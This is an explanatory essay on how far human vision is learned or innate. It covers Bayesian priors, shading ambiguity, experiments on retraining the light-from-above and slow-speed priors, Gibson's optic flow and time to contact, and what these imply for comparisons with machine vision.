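# How far human vision is learned from experience, and what follows for comparing it with machine vision

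## What it means to say that seeing is learned

Visual perception is the process by which an animal or a machine gets information about its surroundings from light. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years over how much of this ability people acquire by looking at the world and how much they have before they start. *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) roughly defines empiricism as the view that knowledge rests on experience, and nativism as the view that important parts of it belong to a person's initial condition. The dispute gained practical importance when engineers began to build machines that interpret photographs after training on millions of them. People now appeal to human learning when they argue about what such machines can do, and much in those arguments depends on what "learned" means.

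### One image, many scenes

A circle on a grey page, shaded smoothly from pale at the top to dark at the bottom, looks like a bump to most people. If they turn the page upside down, the same circle looks like a dent.

Neither impression misreads the ink. A matte surface looks brighter where it faces the light more directly, so the pale upper edge could belong to a bump with a lamp above it or to a dent with a lamp below it. The match is exact. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024), in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, use the standard rule for matte surfaces, which makes the brightness of a point proportional to

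(l_z − q·l_y) / √(1 + q²)

if one leaves out the sideways slope, which behaves in the same way. Here q is how steeply the surface rises toward the viewer as one moves up the page, l_y is how far the light comes from above (negative if it comes from below), and l_z is how far it comes from the viewer's side. Replace the bump with a dent and every q changes sign. Move the lamp from above to below and l_y changes sign. The product q·l_y keeps its value, and so does q², so every point on the disc stays exactly as bright as it was.

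Han and colleagues explain that when the lighting and the surface's reflectance are both unknown, a whole family of flattened and tilted shapes fits the image, besides these two candidates. A flat page with a gradient printed on it also fits, and that is the correct interpretation.

The shape, material and lighting of a scene determine its image. Vision has to work in the other direction, inferring the scene from an image that many different scenes could have produced. This is known as the inverse problem, and it is not limited to trick drawings. *The Phenomenology of Seeing*, a textbook chapter by Kreiman, gives the example of a black box that hides half of a lighthouse. There could be an elephant behind the box, but nobody sees it that way.

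Extra computing power does not help, because the missing information is not in the image. Extra cues help because they add information. A cast shadow may show where the lamp is, and a second eye supplies a second view. But these cues can be ambiguous too. To get depth from two eyes, a visual system must match points in one image with points in the other. Yuille and Kersten (2026) note in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* that this matching is ambiguous unless the system assumes something about the world, for instance that surfaces are mostly smooth.

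Such an assumption, held before the present image is taken into account, is called a prior. It concerns what the world is likely to contain, and it may be learned or inherited. A Bayesian model of vision ranks possible scenes by multiplying the prior by the likelihood, which measures how well each scene would account for the image. For the shaded disc, bump and dent have the same likelihood, so their ranking depends on the prior. People tend to see shaded figures as if the light came from overhead, which researchers call the light-from-above prior. A system with good priors makes the best guesses on average over many images but is still sometimes wrong, so even an ideal observer may "see" illusions (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004, *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*).

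"Assumption" is a figure of speech here. Nobody looking at the disc thinks about lamps, and a prior may be just the way some cells connect. Not everyone accepts the Bayesian description. The philosopher Nico Orlandi, for example, argues that it does not give a good solution to the inverse problem. That dispute is about how vision settles on one scene, and the ambiguity exists whichever account is right.

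The same ambiguity arises in machine vision. Many programs that recover shape from shading give a single answer, which they can do only because an engineer wrote priors into them or because they learned priors from example images. Han and colleagues built a program that returns several shapes for an ambiguous image and has no preferred direction of light. But it still favours surfaces that join smoothly and, in one version, light that comes from much the same direction across the whole picture. Without such assumptions, it could not rule out absurd answers.

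### Four claims that travel together

"We see what experience has taught us to see" is the kind of sentence that can carry any of four claims:

1. Vision uses priors.
2. People learned those priors within their own lifetimes.
3. What a person knows changes how things look at that moment.
4. A machine that learns from data is therefore comparable to a person.

The shaded disc supports only the claim that vision uses priors. The others need evidence of their own.

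Evidence that brains have priors is easily mistaken for evidence that they learned them. Kreiman writes that brains construct an interpretation "that is consistent with our experiences", then discusses the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with wedges cut out of them make a white triangle appear where the page has no edges. The triangle is good evidence that brains add something to their input, but it would look the same whether viewers had learned the rule for completing edges in infancy or inherited it. Accounts of Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who described perception as unconscious inference, are also unclear about where such knowledge comes from. In 2004 Kersten and colleagues attributed to him the view that vision resolves ambiguity with "built-in knowledge"; in 2026 Yuille and Kersten describe the knowledge as "stored in memory". Both phrases fit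 the mathematics, which has no term for where a prior came from.

Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, makes this point at length, with the light-from-above prior as the main case. Nativists and empiricists agree that the mind starts with some structure, and both can describe that structure as priors. Finding a prior therefore doesn't show which side is right, although writers often cite the light-from-above prior as a prime example of innate knowledge. Colombo also shows that "innate" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean that a trait develops in much the same way across many environments, that psychology has no account of how anyone acquires it, or that only natural selection explains it. A prior might be innate in one of these senses and not in another, so many disputes about whether a prior is "really" learned are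 probably about which sense to use.

The claim about present knowledge concerns what philosophers call cognitive penetration, a change in how something looks that is caused by what the viewer believes, wants or knows. A common example is the two-tone image, a photograph degraded into black and white patches until it is hard to recognise. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (Milne, Lisi and colleagues, 2024) describes how adults who have seen the original photograph cannot help recognising its contents in the patches. This leaves open whether the patches then look different or the viewer only judges them differently. The shaded disc gives a reason to keep this claim separate from the one about learning. A reader who has followed the algebra above knows that the disc is flat ink, but it still appears to bulge. A person could have learned a prior in infancy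 and be unable to overrule it now, or could have inherited a prior that changes when a friend tells them something.

Learning from data is neither sufficient nor necessary for a machine to see as people do, because that depends on what the machine ends up doing with images. Han and colleagues trained their program on pictures of objects lit from random directions, and for many of the training patches they added a copy with bumps and dents exchanged, so nothing in the data favoured light from above. An engineer could instead write the rule "light comes from above" into a program that learns nothing, and that program would give the same answer as people about the disc.

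### Three timescales

The past that shapes a person's vision includes millions of years of evolution as well as their own lifetime. People see colour in daylight with three types of receptor and, unlike mice, cannot see ultraviolet light. Visual experience changes neither fact. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* (2022), a review of research on vision and natural scenes, proposes that evolution fits the fixed architecture of the senses to the typical statistics of the environment, while change within a lifetime tunes it to particular surroundings. A person may therefore have a prior that matches the world, such as that light comes from above, but the match doesn't prove that they learned it, because sunlight came from above for their ancestors too.

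Visual development runs from before birth through childhood, and it begins without any scene to look at. Before birth, bursts of spontaneous activity called retinal waves sweep across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, treat these waves as the brain's first training data. If they are right, some of the order in a newborn's visual system comes from adaptation to this activity rather than from sight. It would be odd to describe that order as either "learned from experience" in the everyday sense or fully specified by genes, so "present at birth" does not mean quite the same as "unlearned".

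Recent exposure affects what people see over periods ranging from seconds to weeks. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) distinguishes "structural" from "contextual" expectations. Structural expectations apply by default to nearly everything a person sees, and may be innate or learned over a lifetime. Contextual expectations form quickly and apply in a particular setting. For example, someone who has just seen a flock of ducks is more likely to see a duck in the well-known duck-rabbit drawing. The difference is one of degree, because a contextual expectation can become a default with enough repetition. A visitor to Britain from continental Europe soon learns which way to look before crossing the street, and after thousands of crossings may look the wrong way back at home.

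Experience can shape a single prior over more than one timescale. In their review *Visual perception and natural illumination*, Murray and Adams (2019) describe the prior that light comes from above as at least partly learned, over a surprisingly long period of childhood, and add that recent experience can still shift it in adults. The shift in adults is weak evidence about the prior's origins, though, because an innate prior could also be adjustable.

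### What a machine starts with and what it learns

Most machine vision now relies on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Pixel values go in at the first layer and an answer comes out at the last. The weights usually start at random. Training the network means running examples, called the training data, through it, scoring how far its output is from the target, and slightly adjusting every weight in the direction that would improve the score. This process is repeated many thousands or millions of times.

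A network trained in this way usually has no separate component for its prior. Yuille and Kersten explain that networks commonly learn to infer the probable state of the world directly from the image, without first learning how likely each scene is and how scenes produce images. The network's assumptions are spread through its weights. If nearly every disc with a pale top in the training data was a bump, the network will tend to classify such discs as bumps.

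In labelled training, people supply the correct answer for each photograph, such as "dog" or "teapot". In self-supervised learning, the network has to predict or match parts of its own input, without labels from people. It may have to fill in a hidden patch of a photograph, or give similar internal descriptions to video frames close together in time and different descriptions to frames far apart. Self-supervised learning is the more natural candidate for a model of infancy. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that human infants begin to receive labels for objects only when they begin to understand language, and that newborn animals get few or none.

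Two networks can learn different things from the same images because they differ in inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design that makes it favour some conclusions over others. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it favours local patterns that mean the same thing wherever they occur. A transformer, a later design that came to vision from language processing, can relate any part of an image to any other and must learn from the data which relations matter. In their 2026 paper, Pandey and colleagues call transformers generic learners without built-in assumptions specific to vision, which is fair as a comparison with convolutional networks but too strong if taken literally. Their own transformer depends on at least two design choices, since it receives images cut into square patches and its training rule treats frames within 300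 milliseconds of each other as belonging together.

Engineers have made opposite choices about how much to build into machine vision. *Minimal theory of 3D vision* (2023) contrasts neural radiance fields, which assume three-dimensional geometry when reconstructing scenes from photographs, with Google DeepMind's neural scene representations, which learn three-dimensional space from scratch. The paper associates the first technique with the philosopher Kant and the second with the British empiricists, and places the human brain halfway between them.

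Comparisons with people often involve two kinds of machine. An image classifier takes an image and picks a category from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can be asked how many cups are on a table or whether a tower of blocks will fall. Engineers usually build one by joining a network that processes images to a large language model, which is a network trained on enormous amounts of text, and then training the combination on images paired with captions. The model can then use what people have written about cups and towers as well as the picture. This makes it far more useful than a classifier but harder to interpret as a model of sight, because it may answer correctly based more on what it learned from text than on the image, or answer wrongly because of an error in the language network even when the image network represented the scene correctly.

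### What each side expects to find

According to the 2024 paper by Pandey and colleagues, nativist theories assume that a newborn's visual experience is sparse, noisy and impoverished, so that only rich innate structure could make sense of it. Empiricist theories assume that the experience is well organised across space and time, and good enough to learn from. Few people on either side think that everything is innate or that everything is learned. In Colombo's account, the open question is whether the mind starts with a few general-purpose ways of learning or with many mechanisms and bodies of knowledge that each serve one subject, such as objects or faces.

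A nativist expects infants' visual abilities to appear before the relevant experience and to take much the same form in children whose surroundings differ. An empiricist expects abilities to follow experience, to vary with it, and to be missing or distorted in anyone who went without it. The age at which an ability appears is not enough to decide between them. An ability present in the first days of life could come from very fast learning or from activity before birth, and one that appears at age six could be innate but slow to mature, as adult teeth are.

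Empiricists expect that a network with weak inductive biases will develop an infant's abilities if its training data resemble what an infant sees. Nativists expect it to fall short, or to need far more data than any child receives, until someone builds in the missing structure. Before machines could learn from raw images, both sides had to rely on intuition about how much a newborn's visual input could teach. Researchers can now test this by training networks. If a network succeeds, the data were sufficient for at least one learner of that general kind, which seriously weakens the argument that nobody could learn so much from so little, but does not show that infants learn in the same way. Failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this design, with this training rule and these data, was not enough, and an empiricist can still argue that a better network would succeed.

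## The case that seeing is inference from past experience

The idea that people learn to see is much older than any experiment on infants. According to Kellman and Arterberry (2006), its early defenders relied on theory and thought experiments, and for a long time few people expected better evidence. In 1947 the psychologist Austin Riesen wrote that young babies were too helpless for their innate visual organisation to be observed directly. Much of the evidence for the view therefore comes from the illusions adults see and from attempts to retrain their assumptions.

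### Berkeley, Helmholtz and Gregory

In *An Essay towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley argued that nobody sees distance directly. He reasoned that the distance between an eye and an object is a line seen end-on, which reaches the eye as a single point whether the line is long or short. People do have sensations that accompany distance, such as the strain of turning both eyes inward toward something close, or the blur of an object too near to focus on. Berkeley thought these sensations have no necessary connection with distance, and that people learn the connection by reaching and walking, much as they learn that a red face can mean shame.

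This argument doesn't show that the link between eye strain and nearness is learned. If the eye doesn't receive distance, something has to supply that link, but an animal could inherit it.

Hermann von Helmholtz gave the process its best-known name, unconscious inference, although Ibn al-Haytham had described something similar about eight centuries earlier. Helmholtz's rule was that people see the objects that would normally have to be present to produce the current activity in their nerves. For example, if you press gently on the outer corner of a closed eye, a glow appears on the side near the nose. The pressure excites the outer part of the retina, which light normally reaches only from the nose side. The glow stays there even though you know your finger is causing it. Helmholtz thought the rule worked like an argument from many past cases, made unconsciously. He called his theory empiricist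 and contrasted it with a nativist one.

In a 1980 paper, the British psychologist Richard Gregory compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses. Both go beyond the data, and both can be wrong in systematic ways. One of his favourite examples was the hollow face. From a couple of metres away, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face with its nose pointing outward, and it seems to turn as the viewer walks past. The views from the two eyes provide evidence that the mask is hollow, and at close range most people do see it as hollow. Gregory's explanation was that people know so much about ordinary faces that the hypothesis of an ordinary face overrides this evidence.

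A more general assumption, that objects bulge outward, may partly explain the hollow-face illusion. *Probabilistic Inference and Bayesian Priors in Visual Perception* (Sotiropoulos and Seriès, 2015) includes it among the assumptions that people apply to shapes of many kinds. *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases* (Mazzilli and Schofield) contains a photograph of a real dip, with no face in it, that is lit from below but often looks like a bump lit from above. But the hollow-face illusion weakens when the mask is upside down, which the general assumption would not explain, so something specific to faces probably contributes. People could have inherited that face-specific influence instead of learning it, as with the assumption that light comes from overhead.

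### Bayes' rule and apparent speed

Gregory's comparison was informal. The Bayesian account replaces it with a calculation. For a scene S and an image I, Bayes' rule is

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I)

P(S) is the prior, P(I | S) is the likelihood, and P(S | I) is the posterior, the probability of the scene given the image. P(I) only rescales the posterior probabilities so that they add up to one. Sotiropoulos and Seriès use the example of a moving shadow that might be a lion. The shadow can look equally lion-like in Edinburgh and in Tanzania, but the prior probability of a lion is much higher in Tanzania, so the sensible conclusion is different there.

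The rule becomes simple when the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves. Suppose that a visual system has a prior for speed centred on 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4, and that it measures a speed m with noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying the two curves gives a third bell curve, which peaks at

estimate = m × 4² / (4² + σ²)

If the measured speed is 10 and the noise is 2, the estimate is 10 × 16/20, or 8. If the measured speed is still 10 but the noise is 4, the estimate drops to 10 × 16/32, or 5, because the measurement is less reliable and the prior pulls the estimate further toward zero. The estimate also becomes less certain, with its standard deviation rising from about 1.8 to 2.8.

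This arithmetic fits a real illusion in which lowering the contrast of a moving pattern typically makes it look slower (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014, *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*). In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson proposed that a faint pattern gives a noisier measurement of speed, so a prior for slow motion has more influence on the perceived speed. Sotiropoulos and Seriès connect the same effect with the finding that drivers speed up in fog.

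Weiss and his colleagues also used the slow-speed prior to explain errors about direction. When a line slides behind a round hole that hides its ends, movement along the line's length doesn't change the image, so many combinations of speed and direction fit what the viewer sees. People see the line move at right angles to itself, which is the slowest motion that fits. A thin, faint rhombus moving horizontally seems to drift diagonally, while the same rhombus in strong contrast seems to move horizontally. This single assumption explains all of these effects, and it would improve accuracy on average if most things in the world are still or slow.

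None of this shows that the assumption is learned. Hans Wallach, who described the behaviour of the line behind the hole, attributed it to an innate preference for slow speeds. In 2013, Seriès and Seitz wrote that researchers now commonly thought this preference develops over a lifetime, but that nobody had tested this directly.

Bayes' rule also doesn't specify how the visual system turns a range of probabilities into a single percept. The system might choose the most probable scene or an average, which are the same when the probabilities form a bell curve. It might instead pick a scene at random, with more probable scenes picked more often. Some researchers use this random sampling to explain Rubin's vase, a black-and-white figure that seems to switch between a vase and two faces though the image stays the same.

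### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a proposal about how a brain could carry out this kind of inference. In its usual form, areas of the brain further from the eye send predictions to areas nearer to it, and the nearer areas send back the difference between the prediction and the input, called the prediction error. In the speed example, the prediction is 0 and the measurement is 10, so the error is 10. The estimate then moves by a fraction of the error, 4² / (4² + σ²), which is 0.8 for the reliable measurement and 0.5 for the noisy one, again giving 8 and 5. Supporters of the theory suppose that similar corrections happen at many levels at once, for edges and surfaces as well as whole objects.

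The evidence from brain recordings is hard to interpret. If many neurons signal only prediction errors, an expected stimulus should produce less activity. Seriès and Seitz review brain-imaging studies that fit this, including one in which the usual drop in response to a repeated face was smaller when repetitions were unlikely. However, a study of monkeys did not reproduce that result, and recordings from single cells have often found more activity in cells tuned to the expected target. Both sets of findings could be right if expectation reduces activity overall, but least in the cells that respond to the expected feature.

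Another suggestion is that the brain's spontaneous activity, which occurs without a stimulus, represents its prior. Seriès and Seitz describe a study by Berkes and colleagues (2011) of ferrets at different ages. Spontaneous activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, resembled the average activity that visual scenes produced. The resemblance grew with age and was specific to natural scenes. This is roughly what we would expect if the ferrets were learning what the world looks like. But they were also maturing, and Seriès and Seitz say it is unclear whether visual experience or a developmental programme shapes most of this activity.

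### Retraining the assumption about light

If experience sets a prior, new experience might change it. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) tested this with shaded discs in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, and described the procedure in a conference abstract from the same year, *Re-learning the light source prior*. People looked at the discs with one eye and judged whether each was a bump or a dent. The experimenters varied the angle of the shading to work out where each person assumed the light was, which was roughly overhead. During training, people could also touch the discs. The shapes they felt matched a light 30 degrees to one side of the direction they had originally assumed, so some discs that had looked like bumps now felt like dents.

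After training, people judged the discs by sight alone again, and the light direction they assumed had shifted toward the trained one. The shift also affected how they judged the lightness of a folded card, a different task. Memorising which discs felt hollow would have given them no reason to judge the card differently, so they had probably learned something about light.

A follow-up, *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010), tested whether touch has a special role in teaching vision, as Berkeley had proposed. One group of 11 people trained with touch alone, and another 11 trained with touch plus slightly different views for the two eyes, which made the true shape obvious. The first day's session lasted three hours and alternated training with tests of 192 judgements each. The touch-only group changed its assumption on the first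 day. The other group showed no significant change that day, and on the second day only its last test differed from its starting point.

A third group of 10 received no touch feedback. They got the two-eye information intermittently, on the same schedule as the touch feedback, and learned as much as the people who had touched the discs. Adams and her colleagues suggest that people learn when an initial impression turns out to be wrong, which they call the "oops" factor. Those who could see the true shape from the start never made the mistake. This leaves Berkeley partly right, because people usually touch things after looking at them, so touch often reveals mistakes they have already made by eye.

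The changed assumption was still present several days later, although people had spent the time between tests in ordinary surroundings, where most light presumably came from above. If the prior were a running average of everything a person sees, that ordinary experience should soon have outweighed a few hours in a laboratory. Adams and her colleagues think that people kept a separate assumption for the laboratory. If so, the training may have left the everyday prior mostly unchanged, and the result is better evidence that adults can learn an exception for one setting than that they originally learned the everyday prior from experience.

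Other findings also suggest limits. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, trained people in a similar way and found that the light prior changed when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd shape among several others. In *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, touch altered the apparent shape of a surface only briefly and only near where people touched it, and the paper concludes that the touching probably had not changed their priors.

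The room people are in also affects their assumptions about light. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found that a lamp influenced the apparent shape of shaded figures even when something blocked its direct light from reaching them. Colombo describes an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues in which barely visible shadows overrode the light-from-above prior. The prior seems to be a default that people use when they have almost no other evidence about the lighting.

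### Speed, motion and two-tone pictures

In *Changing expectations about speed alters perceived motion direction*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2011) tried to change the slow-speed prior without giving people any feedback. Twelve people, in two groups of six, took part on five separate days. They watched parallel lines that leaned 20 degrees from vertical. The lines moved either at right angles to their length, right and slightly up, or obliquely, right and slightly down. People pressed a key to report whether the lines moved up or down.

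The oblique and right-angled directions are 40 degrees apart, so away from the ends of the lines, oblique motion at 4 degrees of visual angle per second looks the same as right-angled motion at 4 × cos 40°, or about 3.1 degrees per second. Anyone who expects slow motion should therefore report the right-angled direction too often when the lines are faint, and both groups did so at first.

Each day began and ended with 216 test trials at 4 degrees per second. The 720 training trials in between ran at 8 degrees per second for the fast group and 4 for the slow group. Over the five days, the fast group's bias shrank and then reversed, so that its members reported oblique motion too often. The slow group's bias did not change from day to day. In the Bayesian model the experimenters fitted to the answers, the centre of the fast group's prior moved from 0 to 6.2 degrees per second, while the slow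 group's reached only 0.63.

If people in the fast group had simply got used to pressing the "down" key, their answers during the training trials should have drifted in that direction over the five days, but they showed no consistent drift. The group had only six people, however, and the 6.2 was inferred through the model rather than measured directly.

New expectations can form much faster than this. In *Rapidly learned stimulus expectations alter perception of motion*, Chalk, Seitz and Seriès showed people faint moving dots, with two directions of motion more common than the rest. As Seriès and Seitz recount, people's reports shifted toward the common directions within minutes. When people thought they had seen dots on a blank screen, they mostly reported those same directions. Afterwards, most could not say that some directions had been more common.

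Two-tone pictures, which reduce a photograph to black and white patches, become recognisable once a viewer has seen the original, showing that people can learn from a single look. Nobody inherits knowledge of a particular photograph, so this is an unusually clear case of recognition that depends on personal experience. But the viewer has learned about only one picture, and assumptions about light or speed, which apply to every scene, may arise in a different way. Milne and colleagues found that the ability to use the original in this way emerges late in childhood. Seeing the photograph is evidently not enough, because a child must also be able to use that knowledge to interpret the patches.

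### Chicks raised with light from below

The training experiments all used people who had already spent years under overhead light. In an experiment reported in 1970, Wayne Hershberger controlled this early experience by raising chickens in cages lit from below. If chickens learn where light comes from, these birds should have interpreted shading the opposite way from other chickens. But Colombo reports that they still behaved as though light came from above, and Hershberger concluded that this assumption was probably innate.

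Hershberger tested whether the light prior would develop in chickens that lacked the usual experience, while Adams and her colleagues tested whether human adults who already had the prior could change it. Sotiropoulos and Seriès compare the two results and describe a difference between species, in which people, unlike chickens, can update the prior. But both results could hold for a single species, since an innate prior may still be adjustable.

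Children provide more direct evidence about people. Colombo describes a study in which Thomas and colleagues asked 4- to 12-year-olds to judge a shaded ring. Younger children relied more on the assumption that objects bulge outward, and the assumption that light comes from above gained influence only later. Thomas and colleagues suggest that young children judge shading relative to their own bodies, and that light does not come from a consistent direction relative to the body until children can walk. A chick stands upright soon after hatching, so an inherited assumption about light would be useful to it almost at once. This may explain any difference between the two species.

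Colombo offers another argument for learning, which seems weaker. In 2007 Adams found that people who assumed a particular light direction in one task tended to assume a similar one in others, including searching for shapes and judging how reflective a surface is. Colombo takes this use across tasks as a sign that the assumption comes from a general-purpose learning mechanism. But an inherited assumption could serve several tasks just as well, since light affects all of them.

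A comparison with engineering makes it easy to see why the mathematics cannot settle the matter. In the 1980s Tomaso Poggio and colleagues approached machine vision by choosing the scene that gave the smallest total of two quantities, the mismatch with the image and a penalty for being an unlikely kind of scene. Sotiropoulos and Seriès show that finding the most probable scene with Bayes' rule has the same form. In the speed example, the estimate is the speed s that makes

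(10 − s)² / σ² + s² / 4²

as small as possible. The first term is the mismatch and the other is a penalty on fast motion. An engineer can type in the 4. An animal could inherit it, or could arrive at it by watching things move, and the answer would still be 8 when the noise is 2.

### Whether a prior can fit anything

In a 2012 paper on what they called Bayesian just-so stories, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued more broadly that researchers have so much freedom in choosing priors, likelihoods and penalties for different errors that they can fit a Bayesian model to almost any result after seeing it. A good fit is then weak evidence that the brain does anything Bayesian, especially if a simpler rule of thumb would predict the same behaviour.

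In the worked example, an apparent speed of 5 follows from a prior with a standard deviation of 4 and noise of 4, but also from a prior of 2 and noise of 2, because only the ratio between them affects the estimate. A researcher who knows only how fast something looked cannot recover either number. The model that Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès fitted had up to ten adjustable numbers for each group of six people. Three of these described how noisy the measurement was, relative to the prior, for each length of viewing. In the model's favour, the fitted noise fell as people watched for longer, as it should, although the fitting procedure did not require this.

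In a reply published the same year, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues said that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building theories, so researchers should judge it by its usefulness and test the individual models built within it. This answer is reasonable if individual models can fail those tests. But it also means that a successful model of one illusion gives only limited support to the claim that perception in general is Bayesian.

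Some studies do constrain the prior independently. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli separated the prior from the noise by using both how much people's speed judgements varied and how biased they were. According to Seriès and Seitz, the priors recovered in that study differed between people and gave more weight to high speeds than a bell curve does. Sotiropoulos and Seriès describe a study of tilted patterns in which Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli worked out a prior from people's judgements and separately measured the edges in photographs. The two distributions matched, both favouring horizontal and vertical, and the researchers could not have adjusted the photographs to improve the fit.

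In 2006 Peter Thompson and colleagues reported that at high speeds, low contrast can make a pattern look faster. This also contradicts the simple version of the slow-speed model, because a prior centred on zero can only pull estimates down. An older explanation without priors supposes that apparent speed depends on the balance between two sets of cells, one more responsive to slow motion and the other to fast motion. If low contrast weakens the fast set more at low speeds and the slow set more at high speeds, slow patterns will look too slow and fast ones too fast. A Bayesian could add further assumptions to cover this result, but that is the kind of repair that worries Bowers and Davis.

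### Purves and useful perceptions

The neuroscientist Dale Purves agrees with Helmholtz that images are ambiguous and that the past determines what people see, but he rejects the idea that perception estimates what is in the world. He argues that animals have no access to the true sizes, speeds and surface colours around them, so they cannot check such estimates. They can only act, and some actions turn out better than others. Over time, this process links patterns in the image to perceptions that have led to useful behaviour.

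Purves applies this to a familiar illusion in which a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. He and his colleagues used collections of natural scenes to see how bright a patch usually is when its surroundings are dark or light. A patch that sends a given amount of light to the eye ranks high in brightness among patches with dark surroundings and lower among patches with light ones. On his account, the lightness people see follows this ranking, so the visual system does not have to work out how much light is falling on the scene or how much of it the patch reflects.

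This view is closer to some modern Bayesian models, which also take usefulness into account, than to Helmholtz's. Kersten and colleagues describe an ideal observer that weighs the consequences of different mistakes and need not choose the most probable scene. If getting an object's shape wrong would do harm and getting the viewpoint wrong would not, the observer should put accuracy about shape first. The remaining disagreement is over whether the brain represents probable states of the world at all. This is hard to test with illusions alone, because a perception that led to useful behaviour in the past will often have been roughly accurate.

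Purves includes the evolution of the species in past experience, along with the life of the individual, so his account is not just a theory of childhood learning, although his label "wholly empirical" makes it sound like one. Natural selection could have fixed many of the links between images and perceptions before a person was born. Someone could therefore accept his explanation of the grey patch and still think that a newborn would see it much as an adult does.

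## The case that much of vision is given in advance

Two positions oppose the idea that people see by drawing on past experience. The American psychologist James Gibson (1904–1979) thought that the light reaching a moving animal contains enough information for it to see without inference from memory. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke accepts that infants need assumptions to make sense of what they see, but argues that they are born with some of them. These positions are hard to reconcile because, in Mace's summary of Gibson's theory, no memory or other cognitive structure contributes to perception, which excludes inherited knowledge as well as learned knowledge.

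### Gibson's moving observer

Gibson thought that the argument from ambiguity rested on a mistaken premise, that the input to vision is a still picture. As people walk about and turn their heads, the light reaching their eyes changes in ways that depend on the layout of their surroundings. He also thought it circular to explain perception by prior knowledge, because an animal would need to know about the world before it could perceive it. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, states Gibson's alternative as a hypothesis: for every property of the environment that an animal can perceive, some pattern in the light, however complicated, specifies that property. A pattern specifies a property if the two reliably go together in the animal's normal surroundings.

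Texture gradients, for example, can indicate the slant of the ground even in a still image. The pebbles on a beach are about the same size and equally closely packed throughout, so their images shrink and crowd together toward the horizon. How quickly this happens depends on the slant, so a viewer can judge the slant without knowing the size of any pebble.

Optic flow is the pattern of change in the light at a moving point of observation. Gibson studied it during the Second World War, when he led research on pilot training for the US Army Air Force. He and his colleagues filmed glide landings from the nose of an aeroplane and traced how points in the scene moved across the screen. Everything streamed outward from one spot, the focus of expansion, which was where the aeroplane was heading. If an observer moves at speed V, a point at distance d and at an angle β from the focus drifts across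 the view at a rate of

V × sin β / d

For someone walking at 1.5 metres per second, a post 3 metres away and 30 degrees off the path drifts at 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) per second. A tree in the same direction but 30 metres away drifts at a tenth of that rate. The ratio of the two rates gives the ratio of the distances at any walking speed.

Animals do use this information. Honeybees fly down the middle of a striped corridor, and when experimenters moved the stripes on one wall, the bees shifted to the position where the flow on both sides was equal. Andrew Duchon and Warren found that people walking on a treadmill through a virtual hallway did the same. In another experiment, Warren and colleagues used a headset to move the focus of expansion 10 degrees away from the direction people were actually walking. With a single target in the dark, people ignored the flow and walked toward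 wherever the target appeared to be, which took them along a curved path. The paths became straighter as the experimenters added textured surfaces, which is what we would expect if people were steering by flow. So people use the information Gibson described, but when there is little of it they steer by the target's apparent position.

All of this could be true even if sensitivity to flow were not innate. Warren writes that the visual system adapts to information through evolution, development and learning. He also describes a student project in which Michael Kalish trained a simple network to catch a ball. The network needed fewer rounds of training when the correlation between the visual input and the ball's arrival point was above 0.90, and far fewer when it was above 0.95. Reliable information makes learning easier, so a follower of Gibson could believe that infants learn nearly everything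 about how to use it.

### Time to contact

The best-known application of Gibson's ideas is David Lee's *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* (1976), which argued that a driver could control braking without first working out distance or speed.

Suppose that a ball of width w is at a distance D and is approaching the eye at a constant speed v. As long as it looks fairly small, its angular size is about w/D, and this grows at a rate of w × v/D². Dividing the size by its rate of growth gives

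(w/D) ÷ (w × v/D²) = D/v

which is the time left before the ball arrives. The width has cancelled out. Researchers call this ratio tau.

A ball 20 centimetres wide, 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second has an angular size of 0.02 radians, which is growing by 0.01 radians per second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. A ball twice as wide, twice as far away and moving twice as fast has the same angular size and rate of growth, and will also arrive in 2 seconds. The outlines of the two balls match throughout the approach, so a viewer with one eye and no other cues cannot tell which ball is coming, but can tell when it will arrive. This is probably Gibson's best case, because the image gives the animal the information it needs even though it leaves the scene ambiguous.

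Tau gives the correct time to contact only if the speed is constant. Half a second after someone drops a ball from 5 metres above your eye, the ball will reach you in about another half second, but tau is about 0.77 seconds. Lee and colleagues reported in 1983 that when people faced an accelerating ball, their timing matched tau rather than the true time to contact, which is good evidence that they were using tau. In 1991 Savelsbergh and colleagues found that catchers changed their timing when a ball deflated on its way toward them.

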